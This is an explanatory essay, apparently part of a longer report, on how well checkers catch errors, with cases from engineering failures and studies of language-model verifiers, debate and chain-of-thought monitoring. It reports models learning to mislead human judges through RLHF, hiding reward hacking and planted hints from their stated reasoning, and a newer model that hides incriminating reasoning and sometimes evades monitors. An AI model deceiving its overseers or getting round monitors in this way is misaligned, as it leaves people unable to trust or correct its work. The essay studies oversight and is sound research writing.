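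*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) tested 37 models on more than 12,000 questions and found 160 that all of them got wrong. Each of the 160 had nine wrong options, and if the models had chosen among these at random, about 23% of them would have picked the most popular one. On one question, all 37 chose the same wrong option, and on six others, 36 did. When agreement is that strong, it is reasonable to suspect that the answer key is wrong, but a checker who saw only 37 matching answers couldn't tell whether the mistake was in the key or in the models' answers.

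*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (October 2026) also found strong clustering in models' mistakes. On average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. The 87% isn't evidence that clustering has increased since Kim and colleagues' work, because the questions and measures are different.

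The researchers blame correlated errors for the vote's poor result. These probably explain much of it, but a vote that counts every model equally can also do worse than the best model because weaker models can outvote it. The researchers also point out that at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, and conclude that the group "knows" the answer. That is weak evidence, because if 15 models guessed at random on four-option questions, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time. Having the right answer somewhere in the group is also little use to a checker who can't identify it.

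### Checkers from the same model family

Matching answers mainly weaken re-derivation. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether similarity also weakens a checker that can read the maker's solution. It covered 37 models and nine sets of problems, including mathematics, logic puzzles and factual questions. Each checker saw a problem and a proposed solution, wrote out its own reasoning, and declared the solution correct or incorrect. The checker could also solve the problem itself, so the test mixes reasoning review with re-derivation.

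The researchers compared three arrangements, in which a model checked its own solutions, those of other models in its family, or those of other families. A family here is a series of related models from one developer, such as Llama 3 or Qwen3. They measured how much each verifier helped by its *verifier gain*:

*verifier gain* = *share of accepted solutions that are correct* − *share of all solutions that are correct*

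Suppose a maker is right 60% of the time and a verifier accepts 90% of its correct solutions. If the verifier also accepts 30% of the wrong ones (its miss rate), then out of 1,000 solutions it accepts 540 correct and 120 wrong. This means 82% of the accepted solutions are correct, a gain of 22 percentage points over the maker alone. If the miss rate is 60%, the verifier accepts the same 540 correct solutions but 240 wrong ones, and the gain falls to 9 points.

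Gains from checking were smallest when models checked their own solutions and largest when they checked those from other model families. Models that solved the problems better were more likely to accept wrong solutions from themselves or models in their own family, but slightly less likely to accept wrong solutions from other families. Additional reasoning training raised the Qwen3 models' own accuracy by 35.4% on average and made them much better at checking other families' work, but less useful for checking their own.

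This may be because these models have already checked their work before they answer. Lu and colleagues searched the solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of those from DeepSeek's models, but in only 1–2% of those from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. If a model has already missed an error while checking, asking it to check again is unlikely to help.

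In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 label the points where four reasoning models rechecked a step while solving competition mathematics problems. About 85–95% of the rechecks confirmed the earlier result. Most of the steps may have been right, so this alone isn't a fault. But when the researchers used past experience to predict which rechecks would be unnecessary and told a model to skip them, it wrote up to 20.3% less text with about the same accuracy, which suggests that the skipped rechecks would have caught very few errors.

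Lu and colleagues also measured similarity from the models' solutions instead of relying on family names. They converted each model's solutions into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then compared the lists for each pair of models. The more similar the solutions were, the more often the verifier accepted wrong solutions. Among 108 pairs from different families, greater similarity also went with smaller gains. The result had the same direction when the researchers measured similarity by the probability one model assigned to the other's text. These are correlations, and similar pairs may differ from dissimilar ones in other ways.

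Lu and colleagues found that stronger models were better at checking other families, even though more accurate models share more of their errors, which makes those errors harder to catch. This can happen because stronger models make fewer errors overall. Suppose two weaker models each fail on 5% of tasks and both fail on 1.69%, while two stronger models each fail on 1% and both fail on 0.5%. The stronger checker catches only half the maker's errors, compared with about two-thirds for the weaker one. But if both models in a pair give the same wrong answer whenever they both fail, 50 errors in 10,000 tasks get through with the stronger pair and 169 with the weaker pair.

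The models in this experiment had at most 72 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and came from only a few developers. The effect could be larger or smaller in today's largest models. Still, Lu and colleagues' advice to prefer a verifier that "thinks differently" from the maker takes little effort to follow and doesn't require knowing why the two differ.

### Where shared errors come from

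Choosing a checker from another model family addresses only some of the reasons a maker and a checker make the same mistakes. The remedy depends on the source of the error.

| Source of the shared error | Example | Does another model family help? | What else might help |
|---|---|---|---|
| The brief | Both receive the wrong span | Hardly | Measuring the site or asking the client |
| A tool | Both use the same faulty spreadsheet | Only if it also uses another tool | A hand calculation or a different program |
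| Training | Both have learned the same misconception | Partly | A specialist, or a source outside the training data |
| Difficulty | The problem has a trap that catches most people | Not reliably | A different method, or a physical test |

A wrong brief misleads any checker who trusts it, including an outside firm that has signed the agreed basis of a British bridge design. A model from another family might flag a figure that looks implausible, but so might the original model if asked to check the brief for errors.

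A carefully chosen checker can still repeat the maker's mistake if both use the same faulty tool. Suppose two models from different companies use an office spreadsheet with the formula *wL*²/10 instead of *wL*²/8. For the 8-metre floor beam carrying 10 kN/m, both will report a bending moment of 64 kN·m instead of 80. A reviewer who reads "the spreadsheet gives 64" won't see a faulty step either. To find the error, someone has to open the spreadsheet and read the formula, or calculate the moment without it. AI models that search the same database or rely on the same web page can share errors in the same way.

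A checker from another model family should help most with mistakes that come from training, and Kim and colleagues' figures give a rough idea of how much. Their regression on the HuggingFace data predicts that when two models of average accuracy both get a question wrong, they give the same wrong answer about 54% of the time if they share a company and an architecture, and about 40% if they share neither. If they picked wrong answers at random, they would agree 13% of the time. Changing both the company and the architecture therefore removed only about a third of the agreement above chance. The rest could come from text that all developers use in training, from tempting wrong options, or from mistakes in the answer key, and the regression can't separate these.

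Difficulty is the hardest source of shared mistakes to remove, because part of it comes from the task itself. Eckhardt and Lee's two workers never meet and share no misconception, yet they fail together far more often than chance would predict. The type of task also affects how much a checker can add. Lu and colleagues found larger gains from checking on mathematics and logic than on factual questions, where checking an answer takes essentially the same knowledge as giving it. If neither model has learned a fact, one can't get it from the other's explanation.

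These sources of shared mistakes also weaken reasoning review. A reviewer who has learned the same misconception as the maker will think the faulty step is correct, and one who finds the same problem hard may not notice the mistake even when reading the solution. At Ramsgate, a reviewer who thought a stiff walkway always rests evenly on its feet would have approved calculations based on that belief.

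Review does let readers challenge a shared assumption, but only if the maker writes it down. When a maker and a checker independently report 50 kN per foot, nobody has a reason to ask how they got there, because they agree. If the maker shows 200 kN divided by four, any reader, including a fitter who has watched a stiff frame rock on a moving deck, can question whether the feet share the load equally.

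## Can a reviewer find what is wrong or missing in a convincing argument?

A reviewer can question a written step but can more easily overlook a missing one. The designers of the I-35W bridge in Minneapolis apparently never did one routine calculation, and nobody who reviewed the design noticed. The bridge opened in 1967 and collapsed on 1 August 2007, killing 13 people and injuring 145.

In *Collapse of I-35W Highway Bridge* (2008), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) traced the collapse to the bridge's gusset plates, the flat pieces of steel that connect the bars of a truss at each joint. At U10, the joint where the collapse began, the plates were half an inch thick and should have been about an inch.

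### The calculation nobody did

The missing calculation is short. Holt and Hartmann (2008), in *Adequacy of the U10 & L11 Gusset Plate Designs*, reconstructed it for the Federal Highway Administration, using the forces printed on the original drawings. Two diagonal bars meet at U10. One pushes on the joint and the other pulls, and because they slope in opposite directions, their horizontal effects add up to about 2.72 million pounds. Two plates share this force. Each is 100 inches long and half an inch thick along the line where it would shear, so

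*shear stress* = 2,723,000 / (2 × 100 × 0.5) ≈ 27,200 pounds per square inch

The design rules allowed 15,000. The bridge stood for 40 years because that limit includes a safety margin and traffic rarely reaches the full design load. But the state had added weight to the deck in 1977 and 1998, and on the day of the collapse a contractor had piled sand, gravel and equipment above the joint.

The design firm, Sverdrup & Parcel, had to give the state checked calculations for every part of the bridge. Neither the state nor the firm's successor could find any for the main gusset plates. They did have unchecked sheets from the preliminary design, which covered the number of rivets and the force along the truss but left out the shear from the diagonals. The firm knew how to calculate this shear, because it had done so correctly for the bridge's smaller floor trusses and for a bridge in Venezuela.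 Plates at several joints were also too thin, which a single mistake would not explain. The NTSB concluded that nobody had done the calculation. The pattern of errors supports that conclusion, although papers can get lost in 40 years.

At Sverdrup & Parcel, a checker marked corrections on the original calculation sheets, the designer noted any disagreement, and the checker then confirmed that the designer had made the corrections. This was a good way to find mistakes on a sheet, but the NTSB found nothing in the procedure to ensure that every necessary sheet existed.

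The engineers' recollections suggest how the gap arose. The trainee who drew the joints assumed that someone more senior, probably the checker, would decide the final thickness of the plates. A colleague thought that he and the trainee had probably done the calculations and that others had rechecked them several times. The checker did not remember the project and judged from his timesheets that he had done only preliminary work on it, but the drawings of the plates list him as their checker.

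Government reviewers didn't catch the problem either. Minnesota's reviewers checked parts such as beams, bearings and piers, but not gusset plates. Federal engineers examined a typical joint and objected to its asymmetrical rivet pattern and the shape of the bars' ends. The designers changed both but left the plates half an inch thick. Both authorities relied on a professional engineer's stamp for assurance that the calculations were complete.

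New calculations also missed the fault. In 1979 and again in the 1990s, the state recalculated how much load the bridge could carry, but the national guidance for such calculations did not cover gusset plates. Engineers generally assumed that a joint was stronger than the bars it connected. Anyone who shared that assumption could re-derive the strength of every bar and still approve the bridge.

Holt and Hartmann were specialists who knew what kind of fault to look for, but even their reconstruction at first missed one of the three worst sets of plates. In January 2008 they put the shear in the plates at another joint, U4, at 67% of the limit. By November the NTSB had reported that it was more than twice the limit.

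A list of required calculations would have helped a reviewer. The design firm's 1989 manual sets out 14 steps for designing a joint, and step 13 is the shear check. A reviewer with that list could have noticed that the shear check was missing without knowing how to do one. The NTSB recommended that bridge owners verify both that designers have done the appropriate calculations and that the calculations are accurate. A list can only help a reviewer find omissions that someone has foreseen.

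The NTSB also asked 14 states whether they had ever approved a bridge design that later proved deficient, and 10 said they had. In one case from 2003, the designer assumed that each of the three walls of a concrete box girder carried a third of the load. The middle wall carried 40%, and inspectors found cracks when the first of two bridges was less than half built. A reviewer who knew enough about box girders could have questioned that assumption just by reading it.

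### A computer analysis that steered reviewers away

Calculations have become harder to read since engineers stopped doing them by hand. NTSB investigators heard that state engineers in the 1960s could follow each step, whereas consultants now deliver printouts that show only the results. To check those results, a reviewer has to confirm that the designer gave the program the right inputs, which state reviews don't normally do.

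Accepting a program's results can lead to large losses, as it did with the Sleipner A platform in Norway. The platform's concrete base sank in a fjord during a test on 23 August 1991. Nobody was injured, but *Failure of an Offshore Platform* (Collins, Vecchio and colleagues, 2000) puts the total loss at about $700 million.

The base consisted of 24 hollow concrete cells packed together. The small triangular gaps between them, called tricells, were open at the top and filled with seawater, so their walls had to withstand the water pressure. The walls should have withstood up to 105 metres of water, which is 70 metres with a safety factor of 1.5, but one failed at about 65 metres.

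The designers had used *finite element analysis*, in which a program divides a structure into small pieces and calculates the forces on each. Oil & Gas Journal's *Statoil Cites Design Errors in Sleipner Structure Loss* (1991) summarises the inquiry by Statoil, the company that operated the gas field. The program had divided the base into 23,000 pieces, but the shear forces it gave for the area that failed were 53% of the correct values. Statoil found that the designers had relied on these results with few independent evaluations.

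A simple hand calculation would have exposed the error. NAFEMS, an association for engineers who use computer simulation, revisited the accident in *The Sleipner Incident* (2016). By symmetry, each end of a tricell wall must carry half the total load on the wall. This is *wL*/2, the same formula as for the force on each support of the floor beam. In NAFEMS's simplified model the wall is 5 metres long. Sixty-five metres of water exerts a pressure of about 650 kN per square metre, so for each metre of the wall's height, the shear force at each end is

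650 × 5 / 2 = 1,625 kN

A program that reported 53% of this would give about 860 kN. NAFEMS says that the original engineers apparently never did such a check.

One reason was that the program selected the locations for engineers to examine by hand. It checked several thousand under several hundred combinations of loads and picked out the critical ones. At the ends of the tricell walls, the program understated the force and overstated the strength of the concrete, so it didn't list those locations as critical. Collins and colleagues note that the project's expensive and very formal quality assurance missed the errors too. The designers evidently trusted their figures, since they specified outer walls 490 millimetres thick instead of 500.

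NAFEMS also repeated the finite element analysis and found that the answer depended on how the engineer extracted it from the model. With a coarse grid, one common method gave the wrong direction for the shear force on one side of the section. With the finest grid, its results still varied by about 20% depending on which side the engineer used. Another method gave the exact shear force from the same model. A reviewer who receives only the final number can't tell which method produced it.

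However, Statoil concluded that correct forces alone would not have produced a correct design, because the joint needed its own detailed analysis. The Norwegian concrete code also overestimated the strength of such walls, and predicted that this one would fail at 120 metres of water. A checker who calculated the right force but took the wall's strength from the code could therefore have approved the design, since 120 is well above 105. The University of Toronto's later analysis predicted failure at 62 metres, very close to what happened, but it came from an advanced computer model based on many years of experiments.

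For the replacement, the company returned to the hand methods it had used for its first platforms some 20 years earlier, because correcting the software would have taken time and each day of delay cost perhaps $1 million in lost gas production. By the time new computer results arrived, engineers had designed the whole structure by hand and builders had finished most of it. In April 1993, the new base passed the stage that had destroyed the first one. Collins and colleagues recommend always doing hand calculations, both to check the computer and to understand the structure.

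### Wrong solutions that hang together

An AI model's wrong answer can also look sound to a reviewer, and this seems to happen more often as models improve. *Variation in Verification* tested 14 open language models and GPT-4o, each as both maker and checker. The problems came from 12 benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions, with 2,347 in mathematics, 1,196 on college-level knowledge and 901 that required reasoning about written statements or science. Each maker attempted each problem 64 times. The checkers then judged a sample of these solutions without reference answers. The sample had equal numbers of right and wrong solutions where possible.

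The checkers caught fewer errors when the maker was stronger. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions from Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly weak model, but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B, so its miss rates were 32% and 83%. In the earlier yes-or-no example, a reviewer needed a miss rate below 34% to beat re-derivation. By that standard, this checker would have been worth using on the Llama model's work but not on Qwen3-32B's.

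The comparison used only problems that every maker had got wrong at least once, so harder problems don't explain the difference. Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B come from the same developer, which may have made the second figure worse. But nearly all the checkers showed the same decline in all three subjects.

Suppose one maker is right 60% of the time and another is right 90% of the time, and the checker has these two miss rates and accepts every correct solution.

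| Out of 1,000 solutions | Weaker maker | Stronger maker |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong solutions | 400 | 100 |
| Wrong solutions the checker accepts | 128 | 83 |
| Share correct before checking | 60% | 90% |
| Share correct among accepted solutions | 82% | 92% |

The stronger maker produces a quarter as many errors as the weaker one, but the number that get past the checker is about two-thirds as large. Its work is still safer to rely on, though the check adds little. The study found a similar pattern in practice on 181 fairly easy mathematics problems. The larger of two Gemma models was 10.3 percentage points more accurate than the smaller one, but only 2.5 points more accurate after GPT-4o had filtered both models' solutions.

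The researchers' explanation is that weak models make easily visible errors. In one problem, two people each choose at random from the first six prime numbers, and the task is to find the probability that the sum is even. Llama 3.1 8B correctly wrote that the sum is odd if exactly one of them picks 2, but then counted that case as even and concluded that the sum is always even. Because the solution contradicts itself, a checker can reject it without knowing the right answer.

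A stronger maker might instead forget that both people can pick 2. It would count only the cases where both pick odd primes and get 25/36 rather than the correct 26/36. The solution would contain no contradictions. To find the mistake, the checker would have to notice a case left out of the solution, much as a reviewer of the I-35W design had to notice a missing calculation.

To test the explanation more widely, the researchers had GPT-4.1-mini check wrong solutions from all 15 makers for contradictions, basic mathematical mistakes and missing final answers. These were rarer in the wrong solutions of more capable makers. This fits the explanation, although the result depends on GPT-4.1-mini's judgement of what counts as a surface error.

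GPT-4o was a better checker overall than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, but its advantage shrank when a strong model had written the solutions. In that case, neither checker raised the share of correct solutions by more than about 10 percentage points. Being able to solve a problem did not guarantee that a model could spot a mistake in another model's solution. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B could both solve nearly all of the easiest mathematics problems, but their accuracy in checking solutions to those problems differed by about 10 points.

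All of these models are old now. The decline with stronger makers also appeared with checkers trained to reason at greater length and with a larger model of 235 billion parameters. Newer checkers still miss errors, as GPT-5.2 did in *AdvancedMathBench*, but that result does not compare weak and strong makers, so it doesn't show whether today's best checkers lose as much of their ability when the maker improves.

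### When the reviewer has the wrong answer

*Variation in Verification* also found that checkers rejected correct solutions more often on harder problems. Difficulty had no consistent effect on the share of wrong solutions they caught, except that the two checkers trained to reason at length caught a larger share on easier problems.

The checkers were told to evaluate the solution in front of them, but they often solved the problem themselves and compared answers. The researchers analysed this behaviour in GPT-4o and found that in 39.1% of the cases where it rejected a correct solution to a hard problem, its own answer contained a mistake. A check that looks like a review of the reasoning can therefore fail in the same way as re-derivation.

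In one example, Alice and Bob each have a bag with five balls, one of each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball to hers. The problem is to find the probability that the two bags then have the same contents. Bob chooses from six balls, and two of them have the colour that Alice moved, so the answer is 2/6, or 1/3. Qwen2.5-3B, a very small model, got this right. GPT-4o rejected the solution on the grounds that Bob had to return the exact ball Alice had moved, and gave the answer as 1/5. Even on that reading, the answer would be 1/6.

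Some apparent false alarms are disagreements about what the task is. Another problem states that platypuses are mammals and asks whether it follows that they are reptiles. The options are "yes", "no" and "uncertain". The official answer is "uncertain", because nothing in the problem rules out an animal being both. The checker answered "no", as most people would if they used what they know about animals.

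Solving and comparing can even be worse than tossing a coin. Suppose a question has three options and the checker always picks a wrong one. It will reject every correct solution, because none matches its own answer. When the maker is wrong too, both have picked from the same two wrong options, so the checker will reject only about half of the wrong solutions. Its balanced accuracy is the average of the 0% of correct solutions it accepts and the 50% of wrong solutions it rejects, or 25%, while a coin would score 50%. The researchers give this as the reason checkers scored below 50% on the hardest reasoning questions.

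The researchers also tried two other sets of instructions, with Qwen2.5-72B checking mathematics solutions from all 15 makers. One told it to grade the solution step by step, and the other required it to solve the problem first and refer to its own solution. The main trends from the original instructions appeared under both. The researchers were testing whether those trends would hold, and they did not report which instructions produced the most accurate verdicts. Checkers often solved the problem without being told to, so their behavior may have differed less between versions than the instructions did.

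Krumdick and colleagues' results for GPT-4o are therefore still the more direct evidence on whether a checker should solve the problem before reading the argument, or read it first and risk anchoring on it.

### Training that rewards persuasion

As far as we know, the strong makers in these tests were not trying to fool anyone. But training that rewards a model for winning people's approval can make its wrong answers more convincing. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested this in 2024 in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly.

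*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* reports an experiment in which people judged a model's answers to questions about long texts and its solutions to programming problems, with only a few minutes for each. After the model was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people approved more of its work, although it was no better at the tasks. The share of wrong work they approved rose by about 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 for the programs. The model had learned to select or invent supporting evidence, and to write programs that passed the simple tests people were likely to try.

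These models are also old, and the judges had little time. Still, the experiment identifies a risk for process supervision. If reviewers endorse some wrong steps because they are well written, training will reward the model for writing more such steps.

### Flaws that nobody can locate

One proposed remedy is to have a second AI look for the flaws. In *debate*, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides which one has won. If one system makes a mistake in a long argument, the other can point to it, so the person has to judge only that step rather than find the mistake alone.

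In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described a serious problem with debate that had emerged from experiments with human debaters. A dishonest debater could present a long argument containing a flaw that neither side could locate. Barnes and Christiano called this an *obfuscated argument*. The honest debater might be sure that the conclusion was wrong but be unable to identify which step was flawed.

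Someone can know that an argument is wrong without knowing where. Suppose a maker claims that 8,051 has no factors except 1 and itself, and divides the claim into three parts, saying that it has no factor from 2 to 30, none from 31 to 60, and none from 61 to 89. A quick test uses the fact that if an odd number *n* is prime, dividing 2ⁿ⁻¹ by *n* leaves a remainder of 1. For 8,051 the remainder is 2,274, so the number isn't prime and at least one of the three parts is false, but the test doesn't show which one.

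With a number this small, the checker can try each possible factor and soon find 83. If the number is the product of two 300-digit primes, a computer can still do the test quickly, but no published method would find either factor in a reasonable time on existing computers. The maker may not know which part is false either, so questioning the maker won't help. Here a fresh calculation by another method catches an error that nobody could find by reading the steps, but no such test exists for most long arguments.

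The judge can't reject every argument that the other side calls flawed, because a dishonest debater could then defeat any long but sound argument by claiming that it must contain a mistake somewhere. But accepting every argument in which nobody can find a mistake would let obfuscated arguments win.

### Asking for probabilities instead of faults

In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a way around this called *prover-estimator debate*. One AI system, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. Another, the estimator, states how likely each one is to be true. The prover then picks one and argues that the estimate is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that claim until they reach a question simple enough for a person to judge.

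An estimator can defeat a flawed argument without finding the flaw. Suppose the prover's argument has 100 steps, all of which must be true, and exactly one is false, but neither side knows which. The estimator can give every step a 99% chance of being true. Those estimates are fair, and together they imply about one false step, which is enough to make the argument fail. To win, the prover would have to show that the estimate for some particular step is wrong, and it doesn't know enough to do that.

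The mathematical proof that this works depends on several assumptions. The estimator needs computing power comparable to the prover's, so a very weak AI system can't use the method to oversee a much stronger one. People must judge the simple questions at the end reliably enough, and training must lead both systems to play well. The proof concerns ideal players and does not show that real language models would behave this way.

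The most restrictive assumption is that a true claim has a *stable* argument, in which small changes to the estimates for the steps don't change the conclusion's probability much. Suppose the conclusion in the example needs all 100 steps, and all of them are true, but the prover can't show that 99% is too low for any of them. If the estimator treats the steps as independent, it gives the conclusion a probability of 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and the honest prover loses. If the conclusion needs only 60 of the 100 steps to be true, the same small doubts hardly matter. Many mathematical proofs can fail because of one false step, so an honest prover would need to remove the last 1% of doubt from each step or find a different argument for the same conclusion.

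## Does the stated reasoning show how the AI reached its result?

A reviewer who is checking an argument for false steps doesn't need to know how the AI came up with it. In other kinds of work, how the AI reached its result matters a great deal, because the reviewer treats the written reasoning as a report of what the AI did.

### Argument and testimony

If a reader can confirm every step of a proof, it makes no difference whether the author worked the proof out, copied it from a textbook or wrote it to impress somebody. For example, any two odd numbers can be written as 2*a* + 1 and 2*b* + 1, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers. Their sum is 2(*a* + *b* + 1), which is even. If a proof is machine-checked, meaning that a small program has verified every step, the reader doesn't even have to follow the argument.

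Suppose a builder asks a model to choose between two suppliers of steel bars. Supplier A quotes £98,000 and delivery in three weeks. Supplier B quotes £100,000 and delivery in two. The model recommends B and writes that saving a week is worth £2,000. It has the quotes right, and the reason is sensible. But the files also contain an email in which the builder's director says he likes working with B. If the email decided the choice, the model might have recommended B even if B had been cheaper and slower, and given the lower price as its reason. The director would then be mistaking his own preference for independent advice.

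The quotes don't settle the choice, since someone could argue just as reasonably for A. The builder is relying on the model having weighed price against time, and the text is evidence that it did, like a witness's testimony. The value of that evidence depends on the text's *faithfulness*, which is how closely the stated reasoning reflects what led the model to its answer.

Most technical work contains both argument and testimony. On a calculation sheet for the floor beam, "10 × 8²/8 = 80" is argument, while "span measured from the drawing" is testimony. A report that a search for factors of 8,053 found none is also testimony. Testimony can also be missing, as when the designer of the Miami footbridge chose among its own computer models without explaining its choice.

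### Planting a hint

Researchers can't look up what led a model to its answer, so they introduce a possible cause and check whether the model mentions it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes the procedure. A model answers a multiple-choice question, then answers it again with a hint added, such as a note that a Stanford professor believes the answer is B. If the model switches from C to B, the researchers count the hint as having influenced it. They then check whether the second chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

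*faithfulness rate* = *influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint* / *all influenced answers*

The best-known results come from *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, which Chen and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2025. As Young reports, they tested two models on questions from MMLU, a broad academic test, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They used six kinds of hint, including an expert's opinion, a claim that the model had given the answer before, and an answer key supposedly obtained without permission. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. The chains of thought that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that acknowledged it, so lack of space doesn't explain the omissions.

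Chen and colleagues also studied *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high score in training by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. When models learned in training to exploit hints in this way, the exploit appeared in their stated reasoning less than 2% of the time. Training that rewarded right answers improved faithfulness modestly at first, but the improvement levelled off.

Young repeated the hint test with 498 questions on 12 models with downloadable weights. The hints always pointed to a wrong option, and they changed 10,276 answers. Faithfulness rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, with no clear relation to model size. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice the figure Chen and colleagues reported. Young suggests that the likely reasons for the difference are more explicit hints, possible updates to the model, and a broader standard for what counts as an acknowledgement.

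Young's data show the effect of that standard. In one method, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The other method first searched for keywords such as "professor", counted any match as an acknowledgement, and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of three models.

| What the hint told the model | Faithful, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Faithful, according to the word search and panel |
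|---|---|---|
| You gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| An expert believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question gives this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| This answer comes from unauthorised access to the key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The gap for the expert's opinion probably exists because some chains of thought mention the professor but then justify the professor's answer as if it had been chosen on its merits. Such a text would still be useful to the builder, since it would at least draw attention to the director's email. So the word search is closer to measuring whether a reader is warned, while Claude Sonnet 4's verdict is closer to measuring whether the account is complete.

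The test also wrongly counts a few answers as unfaithful. Suppose a hint changes 180 of 1,000 answers, and the model acknowledges the hint every time. If another 20 answers switch to the hinted option for unrelated reasons, the measured rate will be 180/200 = 90%. A perfectly faithful model could therefore score 90%, but an effect of this size can't account for a score of 25%.

How much a reviewer can learn depends on which text they read. By a rough keyword count, Young's models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5% of their chains of thought but in only 28.6% of the answers written for the user. For GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets this as suppression, but the models were told only to select an answer, so they may have left out the hint for brevity. Either way, someone who reads only the final explanation will miss most of these acknowledgements.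 *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) points out that an AI company's summary of the raw text may also drop the hesitation and backtracking a reader needs to judge how sure the model was.

Stated reasoning can be unfaithful even without a planted hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for contradictions in models' answers to ordinary test questions. A model might answer "yes" when asked whether one bridge is longer than another, then "yes" again when the bridges are swapped, giving different reasoning each time. The two accounts can't both be the real basis for the answers. Models trained to reason at length did better, but not perfectly.

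Another test measures how much the reasoning helps someone predict the model's answers. In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026), a predictor sees a model's answer and reasoning, then guesses its answer to a slightly altered question. Reasoning counts as more faithful the more it improves the guesses. If the steel recommendation was really based on delivery time, a reader should be able to predict that the model will switch to A when A offers the earlier date.

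### Tasks too hard to do without writing

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, accept that a model's chain of thought is incomplete but argue that it is still worth reading. They want to detect misbehaviour, which doesn't require a full account of the model's reasoning. A *monitor*, usually another AI model, reads the chain of thought and flags anything suspicious. Models that cheated on a task or followed planted instructions often wrote openly that they were doing so.

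A model's stated reasoning can show how it reached its result for two reasons. The model may tend to think out loud even when it doesn't need to, and on hard tasks it may need to. Today's language models are mostly *transformers*, which pass information through a fixed number of layers to produce each piece of text. If a task requires a longer chain of steps, each depending on the one before, the model must write intermediate results into the text, which then serves as working memory. Similarly, a person can multiply 6 by 7 mentally but needs paper to multiply two ten-digit numbers, and the calculation uses the intermediate results written on the paper.

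This is a good reply to the hint experiments, because picking the professor's option takes almost no reasoning, so a model can follow the hint without mentioning it. Korbak and colleagues observe that such tests don't separate what a model tends to write from what it has to write. A model might find it much harder to carry out a sabotage plan with many steps without writing out its reasoning.

The argument has limits, and Korbak and colleagues state most of them. Some harmful acts require little reasoning. The text may contain only the innocent part of the reasoning, or a model may use words in ways people can't interpret. A model that becomes able to do more without writing also relies less on the text.

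A chain of thought that mentions nothing improper is therefore weaker evidence than one that does. Suppose 100 of a model's 1,000 recommendations depend on something improper, and the chain of thought mentions it in 25 of those cases. A reader who catches every mention rejects those 25, but 75 of the remaining 975 are still improper. Reading has lowered the share of accepted recommendations that are improper only from 10% to 7.7%. If the chain of thought mentioned the problem in 90 of the 100 cases, the share would fall to 1.1%.

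### Measuring what a monitor can detect

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes 13 evaluations in 24 test environments. Some plant a cause, as the hint experiments do. Others use problems with only a few possible solution routes and ask whether the monitor can tell which one the model took. A third kind asks whether the monitor can predict a measurable property of the result, such as whether a program cheats its tests. The accompanying paper, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, *Monitoring Monitorability*, scores a monitor by multiplying two shares:

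*score* = *share of real cases flagged* × *share of innocent cases cleared*

A monitor that flags 80% of the real cases and clears 90% of the innocent ones scores 0.72. A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores 0, and one that decides by coin toss scores 0.25.

In almost every setting, monitors that read the chain of thought did much better than monitors that saw only the model's actions and answers. Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could nearly match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor, but it needed more computing, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". Asking the model afterwards whether it had used the hint also helped, especially when the monitor could read the model's reasoning about that question as well as its reply. But monitorability was very low on a task designed to reveal whether a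 model was reasoning about how to please the user, which is worrying because the case of the director's email is similar.

A monitor still has to understand what it reads. Li and colleagues gave three AI judges some computer code, another model's analysis of its security, and the correct answer. According to one analysis, the program would set aside too little memory for two copies of a piece of text, because a special character inside the text would make its measured length too short. But copying stops at the same character as measuring, so the copies fit. The argument was wrong whether or not it showed how the model had reached its result. All three judges accepted the analysis, and a human expert rejected it. Across the three models whose analyses they assessed, the judges marked only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect.

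In their other experiment, a monitor correctly identified which answers had changed after a hint, but a simple rule that looked only at the final answers did just as well. A monitor's high score therefore doesn't prove that reading the reasoning helped.

### Newer models write less of it down

OpenAI was fairly reassured in March 2026, when it published *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. But by September, OpenAI was reporting in its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra that the new model had more control over its chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. Astra sometimes escaped detection in tests that instructed it to do so.

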